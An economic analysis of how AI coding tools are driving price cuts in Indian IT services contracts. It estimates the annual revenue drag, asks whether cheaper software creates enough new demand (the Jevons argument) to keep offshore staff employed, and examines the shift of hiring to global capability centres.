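A supplier's gain from a short fixed-price project ends with the project, since the supplier and its rivals will estimate the next one at 7,000 hours. The gain from managed services can last for years because the contracts are longer. Sharekhan (2026), another Indian broker, estimates that the average managed services contract lasts three to five years and expects most of the damage to profits in FY28 and later. Suppose AI arrives at the start of the third year of a five-year contract. The supplier's surplus rises from $150,000 to $180,000 for three years, then drops to $105,000 when the client renews at 30% less. The supplier's accounts may therefore look healthy just before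 its revenue falls.

Rivals make it hard for the supplier to hold its price at renewal. A rival that wins the job at $175,000 gains a surplus of $105,000. The incumbent would rather keep its $180,000, but it could lose the whole contract if it refuses to cut its price, so it matches the bid. The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range-bound at 3 per cent* quotes an April 2026 Kotak report in which every large supplier bids for the same deals "at the same productivity benchmarks". Kotak adds that large incumbents bear most of the price cuts, while mid-sized firms have made up for them by winning new work.

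According to Kotak's April report, a lower price leaves the supplier's margin unchanged if the supplier cuts staff in proportion, but reduces it if the same people stay on the job. The client may instead ask for more work at the old price. Kotak counts this as a loss of margin too, although it protects revenue. In the example, the margin would fall from 72% back to the original 60%.

### Savings promised in advance

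Many clients get part of the saving before renewal because the supplier has already promised it in the contract. This practice is older than AI coding agents. TechCentral reported in December 2023 that more than 80% of the roughly 1,600 deals that the research firm Everest Group tracked that year committed the supplier to some level of savings, up from about 65% in 2019. A former Infosys finance chief said in the same report that clients had pushed for similar terms after the dot-com crash and in 2008. Part of today's pressure on prices therefore probably comes from weak demand and would exist without AI.

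AI has led suppliers to promise larger savings, and sooner. A Gartner analyst told Outlook Business that suppliers used to keep much of the benefit of higher productivity, but now commonly commit to annual cost reductions of 5–10% from the start. Krithivasan also described TCS's commitments as "front loaded", with the company spreading their cost over the life of the contract.

Some suppliers have priced contracts on savings they haven't yet achieved. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Tuoi Tre News, quotes Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, saying that some rivals assume productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years and guarantee their prices despite rising chip costs. If he meant output per person, the hours needed for the same work would have to fall by 41–44%, or about 7–11% a year. If he meant a 70–80% cut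 in hours, the yearly fall would have to be 16–28%. Either way, the client gets its lower price even if the tools save less time than expected, and the supplier pays for the extra hours.

Clients have also begun to add contract clauses that oblige the supplier to pass on any efficiency gain from AI. Nearshore Americas' *Global Clients Demand that Indian Firms Slash Fees* cites an estimate by Coherent Market Insights, a market research company, that 40–50% of new outsourcing deals signed in 2025 had such clauses. These clauses would remove the delay that makes managed services profitable, but they may be hard to enforce because the supplier keeps the timesheets, and a client that pays a fixed price may never see them.

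### Outcome-based and gain-sharing deals

Reuters obtained details of two deals from people familiar with them. Under Cognizant's February 2026 agreement with Daimler Truck, the German lorry maker, the two companies are to split cost savings from AI. Reuters did not report the proportions, and Cognizant declined to discuss specific contracts. If the $75,000 in the example were split equally, the supplier's surplus would be $142,500, more than the $105,000 left after a full price cut but less than the original $150,000. The supplier would have to keep 60% of the $75,000 to maintain its original surplus.

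Splitting the saving also requires a baseline, an agreed figure for what the work would have cost without AI. The previous year's bill is a reasonable baseline in the first year. By the third year the client's systems will have changed, and the client and the provider may disagree about how long a task would have taken without AI.

HCLTech agreed to tougher terms with E.ON, a German utility, in June 2025. It will earn nothing in the first year of a multiyear contract to manage E.ON's cloud systems, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. E.ON declined to comment and HCLTech did not reply to Reuters. If such a contract ran for five years with equal annual payments, a free first year would amount to a 20% discount, and the supplier would have to pay its staff for a year before any money came in.

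TCS reports a much larger shift. Krithivasan told Reuters that about 80% of contracts in its segment for finance, human resources and other business services now depend on outcome measures. An unnamed person said the share had doubled since late 2023. The figure doesn't cover software development or maintenance. TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, told analysts in July that work in the segment had always been mainly transaction-based, with very little time and materials, so the figure doesn't mean that TCS has abandoned hourly billing there.

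A price per transaction works like a fixed price. If a client pays $2.50 for each invoice and AI halves the time an invoice takes, the supplier keeps the saving until the client renegotiates the price. Pricing by business result is harder. A Forrester analyst told Outlook Business that clients and suppliers struggle to define value, which could mean higher sales, more customer interactions or higher profits. Many things outside the supplier's control affect all three. Subramanian said TCS still gets requests for time-and-materials contracts, alongside fixed-price and outcome-based ones.

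### What clients now obtain

Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, reported in December 2026 that AI-related savings for clients had reached 25–40%. Before AI, suppliers typically offered discounts of 15–25% at renewal. The cuts have been deepest in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services, according to Webindia123's coverage of the report, *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

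Individual companies give lower or similar figures. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients want the same work done faster and for 25–30% less, though they don't necessarily get it. C Vijayakumar, the chief executive of HCLTech, roughly estimated that a deal once worth $100 million would now be worth about $80 million (HCLTech's *Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026)). Krithivasan said TCS passes on a gain of 10–15% in most places, over the life of a project.

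The TCS figure may be compatible with Nomura's, even though it is far lower. Krithivasan was answering a question about productivity gains from AI, while Nomura's 25–40% probably includes the discount that clients would have received anyway. The midpoints of Nomura's two ranges are 32.5% and 20%, so AI would account for the 12.5-point difference, which is also the midpoint of TCS's range. If tools save 10–25% of hours on an account, a price cut of 12.5 points implies that suppliers are passing on at least half of the saving and may be cutting prices by more than they save.

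Clients are also reopening contracts before they expire. Analysts cited by Nearshore Americas estimate that clients have reopened 20–30% of current contracts. Nearshore Americas also reports that Jatin Dalal, Cognizant's finance chief, told Nomura in September 2025 that clients used to renegotiate 15–20% of contracts a year. He expected that to rise to 25%, with savings of 20–25%. On Infosys' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Salil Parekh said clients tend to raise the subject when AI companies make progress, sometimes in the middle of a contract.

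Executives told Reuters that uncertainty about AI is making new contracts shorter, but Infosys says its large deals still average three to five years. Shorter contracts would let clients renegotiate prices more often.

Suppliers can refuse to lower their prices. HCLTech turned down deals that would have added at least $1 billion to its bookings for the year to March 2026, and Infosys told analysts it had given up work that no longer made commercial sense. Infosys also said in July that its prices were still rising on average, though by less than it had planned. That average includes new AI work and consulting, for which it says it gets better prices, so it can rise even when older work is discounted.

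### From renewals to annual revenue

A 12.5-point price cut doesn't reduce a supplier's revenue by 12.5% at once, because its contracts expire in different years. If contracts last five years and expire evenly, one-fifth come up for renewal each year:

20% of contracts × 12.5 points of extra discount = 2.5% of revenue a year

AI deflation is the fall in revenue from existing work as suppliers pass AI savings on to clients. Only the extra discount counts towards it, because suppliers were already giving the other 20% before AI and their past growth rates reflect that.

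Nomura expects AI deflation to take 3–4% off the revenue of Indian IT companies in FY27. Kotak started 2026 with a base case of 3.5% and in July raised its assumption to the upper end of a 3–3.5% range, according to The Tribune's *IT sector likely to see weak 1QFY27*. Amar Ujala's *मुनाफे की जगह नुकसान* (2026) reports that Kotak expects losses of 3–3.5% a year until FY28. By these estimates, the 2.5% from the renewal calculation is 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points too low. The table shows how it changes under different assumptions.

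| Illustrative assumption | Extra revenue lost each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year contracts, discounts 12.5 points deeper | 2.5% |
| Four-year contracts | 3.1% |
| Three-year contracts | 4.2% |
| Five-year contracts, only 65% of revenue exposed to AI | 1.6% |
| Share of contracts repriced each year rises from 17.5% to 25%, and discounts from 20% to 32.5% | 4.6% |
| Share repriced rises from 17.5% to 25%, discounts stay at 22.5% | 1.7% |

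Contract length alone could explain the gap, since Infosys and Sharekhan describe contracts of three to five years, which would average about four. Early renegotiation could also explain it. The last two rows both use Dalal's numbers for how often clients renegotiate, but one uses Nomura's discounts and the other uses Dalal's, which had not grown deeper. The result depends mostly on which discounts are right.

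Time-and-materials work may explain more, because clients can cut the hours without waiting for a renewal. These contracts bring in 43% of Cognizant's revenue. If AI reduced the hours billed on them by 4% in a year, a company with Cognizant's mix would lose 1.7% of its total revenue on those contracts and another 1.4% through renewals of the rest. The combined 3.1% is within both brokers' ranges. Clients also take some work in-house, and a broker could count that lost revenue as deflation.

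Commitments like those at TCS front-load the discount, so revenue falls sooner. If a supplier spreads the 12.5 points evenly over five years, only a fifth of its contracts are affected in the first year, and each loses 2.5%, so the supplier loses 0.5% of its revenue. The annual loss would take five years to reach 2.5%. A front-loaded discount costs the full 2.5% in the first year.

HCLTech's Vijayakumar said that the 40% of the industry most at risk, including application support, infrastructure operations and customer support, could shrink by 3–5% a year, and that this meant 2–3% a year for HCLTech. An analyst pointed out that renewal discounts of 10–15% over the life of a deal had already cost about 3–5% a year before AI, and Vijayakumar replied that the new decline was in addition to that. Kotak later described HCLTech's 3–5% as an estimate for the whole industry. If it applies to only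 40% of the industry, the loss across the whole industry would be 1.2–2% a year. HCLTech's own 2–3% implies that 60–67% of its revenue comes from the services at risk, which suggests that Indian suppliers may be considerably more exposed than the average IT company.

Jefferies, an American investment bank, estimated in 2025 that AI could reduce existing IT services revenue by 20% between FY25 and FY30, or about 4% a year. Like the others, this estimate relies heavily on what suppliers choose to disclose, and no large Indian firm publishes the share of its contracts it has repriced.

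### Is the repricing nearly over?

Nomura thinks the effect will begin to ease within two or three quarters. It argues that much of the business has already had one round of price cuts, and that comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant suggest the pace is no longer rising. Kotak's April report called the effect cyclical and expected it to last two or three years, before new kinds of work took over. CLSA, another broker, found no evidence that AI had caused a major contraction in large deals or in big companies' IT services budgets, according to Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

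Even at a steady pace, revenue from existing work shrinks every year. The drag disappears only if clients who have already had one AI discount go back to asking for the older 15–25% at the next renewal. In that case, the supplier with five-year contracts loses 2.5% a year for five years, about 12% in all, and then no more. If clients get 25–40% again at the second renewal, the loss continues at 2.5% a year.

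Most contracts may also not have been through a first round of renegotiation. In April 2026 Vijayakumar said that very little of the effect had appeared in HCLTech's reported results and that it would come in FY27 and later. In July Krithivasan said it was difficult to quantify how much of TCS's business had already passed on its gains, and Parekh declined to give a figure for Infosys. At Dalal's rate of 25% a year, clients would have renegotiated about half of all contracts between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026.

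The contracts that clients reopened in early 2025 may also have the most room for another price cut. Their prices reflect what autocomplete and early agents could do, and models have improved a great deal since. Kotak raised its estimate in July because AI models had improved at software tasks faster than it expected. Its November report, covered in Webindia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026), warned that banks' use of AI agents could put further pressure on traditional revenue. In October, Infosys lowered its FY27 revenue growth forecast from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026) attributes this to weak volumes as well as clients' demands for productivity savings, so the lower forecast is only partial evidence about prices.

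Further price cuts are most likely in software development. Vijayakumar told analysts that better models could increase deflation there, but that even the latest ones had very limited ability to fix live systems without a person. A second 30% cut in the example would lower the price from $175,000 to $122,500, and the supplier would have to do the job in 4,900 hours to keep its margin. If the tools can't save that many hours, or cost too much to run, more suppliers will refuse the work, as some already do.

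Repricing is unlikely to end quickly, even without better models, because contracts run for three to five years. If it began in earnest in 2025, the last of those contracts will come up for renewal between 2028 and 2030, unless clients reopen nearly all of them early. Kotak's forecast of a drag of about 3% a year through FY28 is therefore more plausible than a drag that fades during 2027. Suppliers that mostly write and maintain code will probably lose more than 3% a year.

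## Can cheaper software create enough new work to keep offshore staff employed?

If AI takes about 3% a year off the revenue from existing work, suppliers can keep their staff busy only by selling more work. Many people in the industry expect lower prices to increase sales, because clients have a backlog of software work that they want but have not paid for at past prices. How much of the backlog turns into orders depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity needed to keep offshore staff employed is easy to calculate, but the actual elasticity is much harder to estimate.

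### Where the argument comes from

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better engines would make Britain use up its coal faster, although many people hoped they would make it last longer. He treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burned. In his example, if a blast furnace needs less coal, iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and owners build more furnaces until the industry burns more coal than before.

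Jevons' main evidence was the steam engine, which raised about ten times as much water per bushel of coal in 1859 as in 1769. Hardly anyone had used Thomas Savery's wasteful early engine, which Jevons said "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The backlog argument applies the same idea to software that costs too much to build.

Jevons thought labour worked the same way. He wrote that machinery puts people out of work at first, but that demand for the cheaper product eventually creates more jobs than before, as seamstresses had found with the sewing machine. However, he excluded household coal, about a third of the total, because he thought savings there would mostly last. He also accepted that consumption might not rise "within a single branch" of industry, and expected growth in other branches to make up for it, which would be little help to an offshore engineer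 who works in only one.

In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), the economist James Bessen tested this idea on two centuries of data from the American textile, steel and car industries. Jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more, but later productivity gains brought job losses. He attributes the change to a fall in the price elasticity of demand. When cloth was expensive, each price cut brought in many new buyers, but by the middle of the twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts added few sales.

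Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella also invoked Jevons in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, though he was talking about the use of AI, not programmers' jobs. Krithivasan's remark that TCS's clients often respond to savings with more work rests on the same idea. Nasscom expects AI to widen the industry's role through modernisation, data, cybersecurity and AI governance, according to IANS's *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). An article in Communications Today calls this the "Jevons Moment" and describes it as a market expansion larger than any the industry has seen.

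The boldest version of this argument comes from a blog essay, *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), which openly assumes that people's need for software has no limit. The essay's examples are dentists, schools and government departments that have bad websites because they can't afford better ones, and small businesses that get by with a spreadsheet and a group chat. It also assumes that agents will take over reviewing, testing and running software as well as writing it. If both assumptions are right, the world will get far more software without necessarily needing more people to make it.

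### How elastic demand would have to be

Suppose AI cuts the hours needed for each piece of work by a share g. The supplier passes on a share φ of that saving, so the price falls by φg. If the elasticity is ε at every price, the amount of work that clients order is multiplied by (1 − φg)^(−ε). Total hours are the amount of work times the hours per piece, so they change by a factor of:

(1 − g) × (1 − φg)^(−ε)

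A result of 0.84 means 16% fewer hours, and 1.20 means 20% more. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume a 30% saving in hours.

| Illustrative case | Price | Work ordered | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass-through, ε = 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Full pass-through, ε = 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Full pass-through, ε = 1 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Full pass-through, ε = 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
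| Half pass-through, ε = 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Half pass-through, ε = 2.2 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

With full pass-through, the break-even elasticity is exactly one, meaning that employment holds steady if clients keep their budgets fixed. In the earlier example, AI cut the price of a job from $250,000 a year to $175,000. A client with a fixed budget would spend the $75,000 it saved on 3,000 more hours of work, and the supplier would need as many people as before.

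The less of a saving a supplier passes on to clients, the more elastic demand must be to keep headcount steady. The break-even elasticity is ln(1 − g) ÷ ln(1 − φg), where g is the share of hours saved per job and φ is the share of the saving passed on. A supplier that keeps half of a 30% saving needs 30% fewer hours per job but cuts its price by only 15%, so elasticity has to reach about 2.2. Keeping more of the saving therefore improves the supplier's margin but leaves it with fewer staff.

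On real client accounts, the tools probably save 10–25% of hours, and AI seems to have taken about 12.5 percentage points off prices. At those rates, the break-even elasticity, meaning how strongly demand must respond to lower prices to keep the same number of staff employed, is between 0.8 and 2.2, and about 1.4 at the middle of the savings range. It falls below one only when a supplier cuts its price by a larger percentage than it saves in hours, which no supplier can do for long.

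The formula also assumes that people do the same share of the new work as of the old. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points, whereas the formula gives 20% more hours. Most of the loss comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and is close to zero at 8. The simulation can't forecast what will happen in Bangalore, but it suggests that an elasticity a little above one may not be enough to keep staff employed.

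### Work that doesn't grow when it gets cheaper

When a hospital group pays a supplier to maintain its billing system, cheaper repairs don't create more faults to fix. The client's existing systems set the volume of this kind of work, so the elasticity of demand is close to zero and a 30% saving in hours leaves about 70% of the work. Maintenance resembles household coal use, which Jevons left out of his argument that efficiency increases consumption.

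Most suppliers have a mixture. If 60% of the hours are on fixed work and clients' demand for the other 40% has an elasticity of 1.5, full pass-through gives:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1.20 = 0.90

The supplier needs 10% fewer hours, even though demand for its new development work is quite elastic. The table shows other illustrative mixes, again with a 30% saving and full pass-through.

| Share of hours on fixed work | ε = 0.5 on the rest | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
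|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The share of work that doesn't grow when software gets cheaper matters about as much as the elasticity of demand, and the large suppliers don't publish that share. Their mix of contract types is no substitute, because a client can pay by the hour for routine maintenance or agree a fixed price for a new system.

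Cheaper software can add a little work on existing systems, because clients leave minor requests open for months and a cheaper team can clear them. New systems also need maintenance, so a burst of development now creates support work for years afterwards. Both effects help offshore staff, but the second takes time to build up, while the hours spent on existing systems fall as soon as AI tools arrive.

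### What else the client pays for

When a bank orders a new feature, the supplier's bill is only part of the cost. The bank's managers have to agree on what they want, its staff test the result, its security team reviews it, and branch employees learn to use it. The change might also break something else.

Suppose the supplier charges $100,000 for a change and the bank spends another $100,000 on these other things. A 30% cut in the supplier's price lowers the total from $200,000 to $170,000, or 15%. A project worth $180,000 to the bank now goes ahead, but one worth $150,000 would go ahead only if the whole cost fell by 30%. In the formula, this has the same effect as halving the pass-through. With an elasticity of 1.5, hours fall to 0.89 times their original level instead of rising to 1.20 times. If the supplier also keeps half of its saving, the bank's total cost falls by only 7.5%, and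 keeping hours unchanged requires an elasticity of about 4.6.

Part of the supplier's own bill is also slow to fall. Forrester's *The “Death” Of IT Services Is Greatly Exaggerated* puts coding at roughly a third of project effort, close to the 35% assumed earlier. Forrester uses this to reassure suppliers, since the other two-thirds still needs people, but it also limits how much cheaper a project can get, and so how many new projects a client will order.

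These other costs also affect employment in the long run. If half the client's cost never falls, the total can't fall by more than half, which limits new orders, while the hours per job can keep falling towards zero. With an elasticity of 3 and full pass-through, a 30% saving in hours per job raises total hours to 1.14 times their starting level and a 50% saving raises them to 1.19, but an 80% saving cuts them to 0.93. Employment could therefore grow for some years under AI and then shrink, even if clients' preferences don't change.

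AI may also cut the client's costs. A bank that uses agents to draft requirements and run acceptance tests would get closer to the full 30%, and the break-even elasticity would move back towards one. Banks have reason to adopt agents more slowly than their suppliers do, because it is the bank that answers to the regulator when a change goes wrong.

### Is there a backlog?

Old code is the best evidence that cheaper software could create new work. Companies have kept decades-old systems running largely because replacing them cost a lot and might fail. In October 2026 Cognizant said that it had used AI to rebuild a transport management platform for the logistics company Odyssey at a net saving of 37% compared with the conventional approach, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). If suppliers passed on the full saving, clients would have to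 order 59% more of these projects to keep suppliers' revenue unchanged.

The backlog argument depends on clients buying work they would not have bought at full price, and it is unclear from Cognizant's example whether Odyssey would have paid that price. Modernisation is also one-off work, and once a client has replaced a system, the supplier may lose the income from maintaining the old one.

Suppliers expect more work to come from AI itself. *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the broker Systematix expects businesses to need help integrating AI products, managing their data and deploying AI at scale. *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work* (Punit, 2026) describes Indian firms seeking this kind of work from American companies. Clients order such work because AI products exist, and would order much of it even if code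 cost the same as before, so the demand is not really a Jevons effect. Systematix does point to one true price effect, in which cheaper tokens make more uses of AI worthwhile and so lead to more installations.

Nasscom estimates that AI agents could add $300–400 billion to the spending that technology services firms worldwide could compete for by 2030. Indian firms have about 20% of the global market, according to NITI Aayog, and the same share of the new spending would be $60–80 billion. To reach that, the industry's revenue from AI services, which Nasscom puts at $10–12 billion, would have to grow five- to eightfold in about four years. Some of that money would come out of other projects. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asks whether today's AI revenue is new demand or a replacement for older services, since total revenue has grown only modestly.

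Small buyers are the most speculative part of the backlog. NITI Aayog sees mid-sized businesses as a market for services that combine people and agents. It expects new markets of all kinds to add $100–120 billion to Indian technology revenue by 2035, or roughly two percentage points of growth a year. Some of that would come from software products and data centres, which employ fewer people per dollar of revenue than services. The study's expert council included the heads of Tech Mahindra and Genpact, both large suppliers, so the estimate is probably somewhat optimistic.

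The closest evidence on demand from small buyers comes from app stores. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software made for use inside companies. A dentist who pays for a booking system already intends to use it, so the app stores are only weak evidence against a backlog of demand among small businesses.

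Budgets are a more immediate problem. Indian IT services growth has been slowing for four years, partly because clients have cut discretionary spending, according to IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). If clients had many projects waiting for a modest price cut, the discounts of 2025 and 2026 should have led them to start some. Instead, Kotak reported that software development volumes have fallen. This doesn't settle the matter, because a weak economy could be hiding extra demand created by lower prices.

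According to Webindia123, CLSA expects AI work to outweigh the price cuts by FY30, but attributes the healthy growth in order books to cost-saving and vendor-consolidation deals. In a consolidation deal, a client moves work from several suppliers to one in return for a lower price, so one supplier gains orders that the others lose. CLSA also warns that hardware and software companies could take a larger share of AI spending at the expense of services. If a client keeps its technology budget constant but spends more of it on tokens and servers, it has less left for people.

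### Offshoring, cloud and packaged software

Software has become cheaper before, and employment in the industry kept growing each time. The details are less encouraging than the pattern.

Offshoring was probably the largest price cut that software clients have ever had. Companies ordered far more software once they could buy it at Indian rates, and India's technology workforce grew to nearly six million, which is good evidence that demand responds to price. But offshoring lowered the cost of an hour without reducing the hours a project takes, so any price elasticity above zero would create jobs. If moving the work halves the price and the elasticity is only 0.5, clients order 41% more work and total hours also rise by 41%. The growth of the Indian industry therefore can't show that elasticity is above one, which is roughly what is needed to keep staff employed when AI reduces the hours per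 project.

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power instead of buying servers, reduced the work of installing and maintaining machines but created years of projects to move old systems onto rented ones. NITI Aayog lists cloud among the reasons global technology services passed $1 trillion in 2019, and credits cloud migration for part of the industry's surge during the pandemic. The comparison with AI is weak because cheap computing mostly complements programmers, making more programs worth writing without shortening the time to write each one. Growth also slowed sharply after 2022, which fits the view that clients had brought forward projects they would have ordered later.

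Packaged software is closer to AI, because it did save hours. A manufacturer that bought a standard accounting system no longer paid programmers to write its own. Suppliers still did well, because every client wanted the package adapted to its own procedures and connected to its other systems. NITI Aayog includes these large business packages among the causes of growth in 2015–2020. AI differs because agents can now do part of the adaptation work that people had to do then, although they still struggled to configure large business systems in a benchmark mentioned earlier. Many buyers of packaged software were also computerising their factories and warehouses for the first time, whereas the banks and insurers that buy most from Indian firms have had software for decades.

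### How elastic is demand for software?

No published study appears to directly measure how much demand for offshore software work rises when its price falls. The closest evidence is from the United States, where Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, divided inflation-adjusted software output by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers kept rising. It reached 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

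If prices fell as fast as output per developer rose before 2022, these growth rates imply an elasticity of about 2.3. That is too high, because it attributes all the growth in those years to lower prices, including growth that came from smartphones and online shopping. If output would have grown 5% a year without any price cut, the elasticity drops to about 1.0. Nobody knows how much growth to subtract, and the estimate is very sensitive to that figure.

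Bessen finds it hard to see why a 50% gain in productivity from AI would not increase jobs, since a 150% gain between 2003 and 2025 did. One reason it might not is that the gain could arrive faster than output grows. With output growing 9.3% a year, the industry needs about four and a half years to absorb a 50% gain, so developers would lose work in the meantime if the gain arrived in two. Offshore suppliers would take longer because they grow more slowly. At 4% growth a year, they would need about nine years to absorb a 30% saving in hours.

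American developers are also a poor comparison for offshore staff because many of them work for companies that sell software products, where a better product can attract millions of new users. Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining in the United States for decades. In American statistics, programmers mostly write code from someone else's designs, as many offshore staff do. Some of their jobs moved to India, so better tools don't explain the whole decline, but growth in total software employment did not protect them.

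Suppliers' own experience can instead make demand look more elastic than it is. A company that cuts its price may win work from its rivals, and its chief executive may reasonably conclude that demand is elastic, but the industry as a whole gains no work from those orders. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), which applies the Jevons argument to software, says the size of the demand response is "an empirical question" and that higher productivity does not determine the answer.

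A price elasticity of demand of 1 to 1.5 seems a reasonable guess for new development work, with something close to zero for maintenance. If AI saves 17.5% of hours, prices fall by 12.5%, and 60% of work does not respond to price, total hours drop by about 10–13%. To keep hours level over five years, suppliers would need other sources of growth, such as AI integration, to add 2–3% a year to the volume of work. If AI saves 30% of hours and suppliers pass the full saving on to clients, they would need 2–4% a year. That growth is possible if client spending recovers, but Infosys expects its revenue to grow by only 1–2% in FY27, including its new AI work.

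## Who will do the new work?

Keeping offshore staff busy would take roughly 2–4% more work each year, but that work may not go to the large offshore suppliers. A client can give a new project to its own staff, working with AI, or to its own global capability centre (GCC) in India. It can also hire a mid-sized supplier, or pay an AI company or software maker to install that company's product. Indian engineers would do most of the work in a GCC or at a mid-sized supplier, so a fall in headcount at TCS or Infosys doesn't by itself mean that India has lost the jobs.

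### Clients' own staff

Industry executives told Reuters in August 2026 that they were losing some work altogether, because customers were using AI to move tasks in-house. The report, carried by Tuoi Tre News, names none of these customers and gives no figure for the lost work. These omissions are only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because suppliers have no reason to publicise lost contracts and much of this work probably ends quietly when contracts expire.

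The best-known public case is in customer support. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors, so most of the lost work had been theirs. In 2025 it started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. A comparable case in software maintenance is hard to find.

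If a bank moves work in-house and its existing engineers use agents to clear tickets that used to go to Chennai, the offshore job disappears and no new job replaces it. If the bank hires engineers to do the work instead, the job moves to another employer, possibly in another country.

The gap in pay makes the second option expensive at home. Suppose a client's own engineer costs $80 an hour and an offshore team charges $25, but the engineer must also spend 20 hours explaining the offshore job and checking the result. A 100-hour job then costs $4,100 offshore and $8,000 at home. If both sides use the same AI tools and the 20 hours don't change, the home engineer becomes cheaper only when the tools cut the job to less than about 29 hours. That is a 71% saving in time, far more than the 10–25% that seems realistic on most accounts. A 40-hour job would need a saving of only 27%.

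Clients will probably take back small fixes and prototypes first and leave large migrations offshore. AI could also push some hiring towards India, which is a question for the labour-market studies.

### Global capability centres

The number of GCCs in India grew 32% between FY21 and FY26, to 2,117, and they employ about 2.36 million people, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026). In December 2025 PIB, the Indian government's press office, published a projection that GCCs would have $105 billion in revenue and more than 2.8 million staff by 2030. They have reached 94% of that revenue but only 84% of the headcount, and would have to add about 110,000 people a year to meet the staff projection.

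Recruitment firms' totals for GCC hiring differ a lot. The table uses figures from Taggd's *As GCCs hire more, the focus shifts from headcount to capability*, which cites the recruiter Xpheno; TechRepublic's *India GCCs Lead AI and Cloud Hiring as IT Services Trail* (2026), which cites TeamLease Digital; and HAN Digital's *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026).

| Count | Period | Added by GCCs | Added by IT services firms |
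|---|---|---|---|
| Xpheno | FY25 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Xpheno | FY26 | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| TeamLease Digital | FY26 | nearly 200,000 | 110,000 |
| HAN Digital | April–September 2025 | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| HAN Digital, projected | April–September 2026 | 30,000–32,000 | 22,000–25,000 |

HAN Digital's last column also includes consulting and product engineering companies. All three firms put GCCs ahead, but their FY26 figures are hard to reconcile with Nasscom's, which show 135,000 net additions for the whole industry, GCCs included. TeamLease's two groups alone total about 310,000. Growth over a longer period is a better guide to the true rate. Taggd says the GCC workforce grew from 1.7 million to 2.3 million in five years, or about 120,000 a year. If GCCs added that many in FY26, the rest of the Indian industry grew by only about 15,000.

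GCC hiring has also slowed in FY27. HAN Digital projects that it will fall by about a third, about the same as at the suppliers. Even so, GCCs would add about twice as many people as the five largest Indian IT companies, which added 16,055 between April and September (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026).

The slowdown is uneven. Business Standard's *GCC tech hiring falls 3.5% in Q2FY27 as firms turn selective* (2026) reports that GCCs' demand for software and digital engineering staff fell 11% in July to September from the previous quarter, while demand for AI and data staff rose 14%, according to the staffing company Quess. In an August survey by Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry, 52% of GCCs planned to add staff in FY27 and 26% expected to cut staff, according to Prokerala's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion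 in FY27* (2026).

When a client opens a GCC, jobs can stay in India at higher pay because the client no longer pays the supplier's margin. In the earlier example, the client paid $3.83 million a year for a team of 100 that cost the supplier $1.53 million in pay, benefits and office space. MOAR Advisory (2026), a consultancy, estimates that GCCs pay 20% more than IT services firms for equivalent roles. The same team would cost a GCC about $1.84 million a year, leaving nearly $2 million to cover local management, recruitment and the move.

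That margin makes the raise affordable, but managers usually give other reasons for opening a centre. A Deloitte partner quoted by TechRepublic lists data protection, regulation and control of intellectual property. Companies building their own AI models on sensitive data have a particular reason to keep the work on their own premises.

Rajesh Nambiar, the president of Nasscom, describes the pay difference more modestly, as "a little bit more", in The Core's *India's GCC Boom Is Happening Faster Than Expected* (2026). He says staff mostly move from suppliers to GCCs and rarely go back. In the Taggd survey, 41% of GCCs' outside hires came from IT services firms, 32% from other GCCs, and 27% from start-ups and product companies. Those shares add up to 100% without new graduates, so they probably cover experienced staff only.

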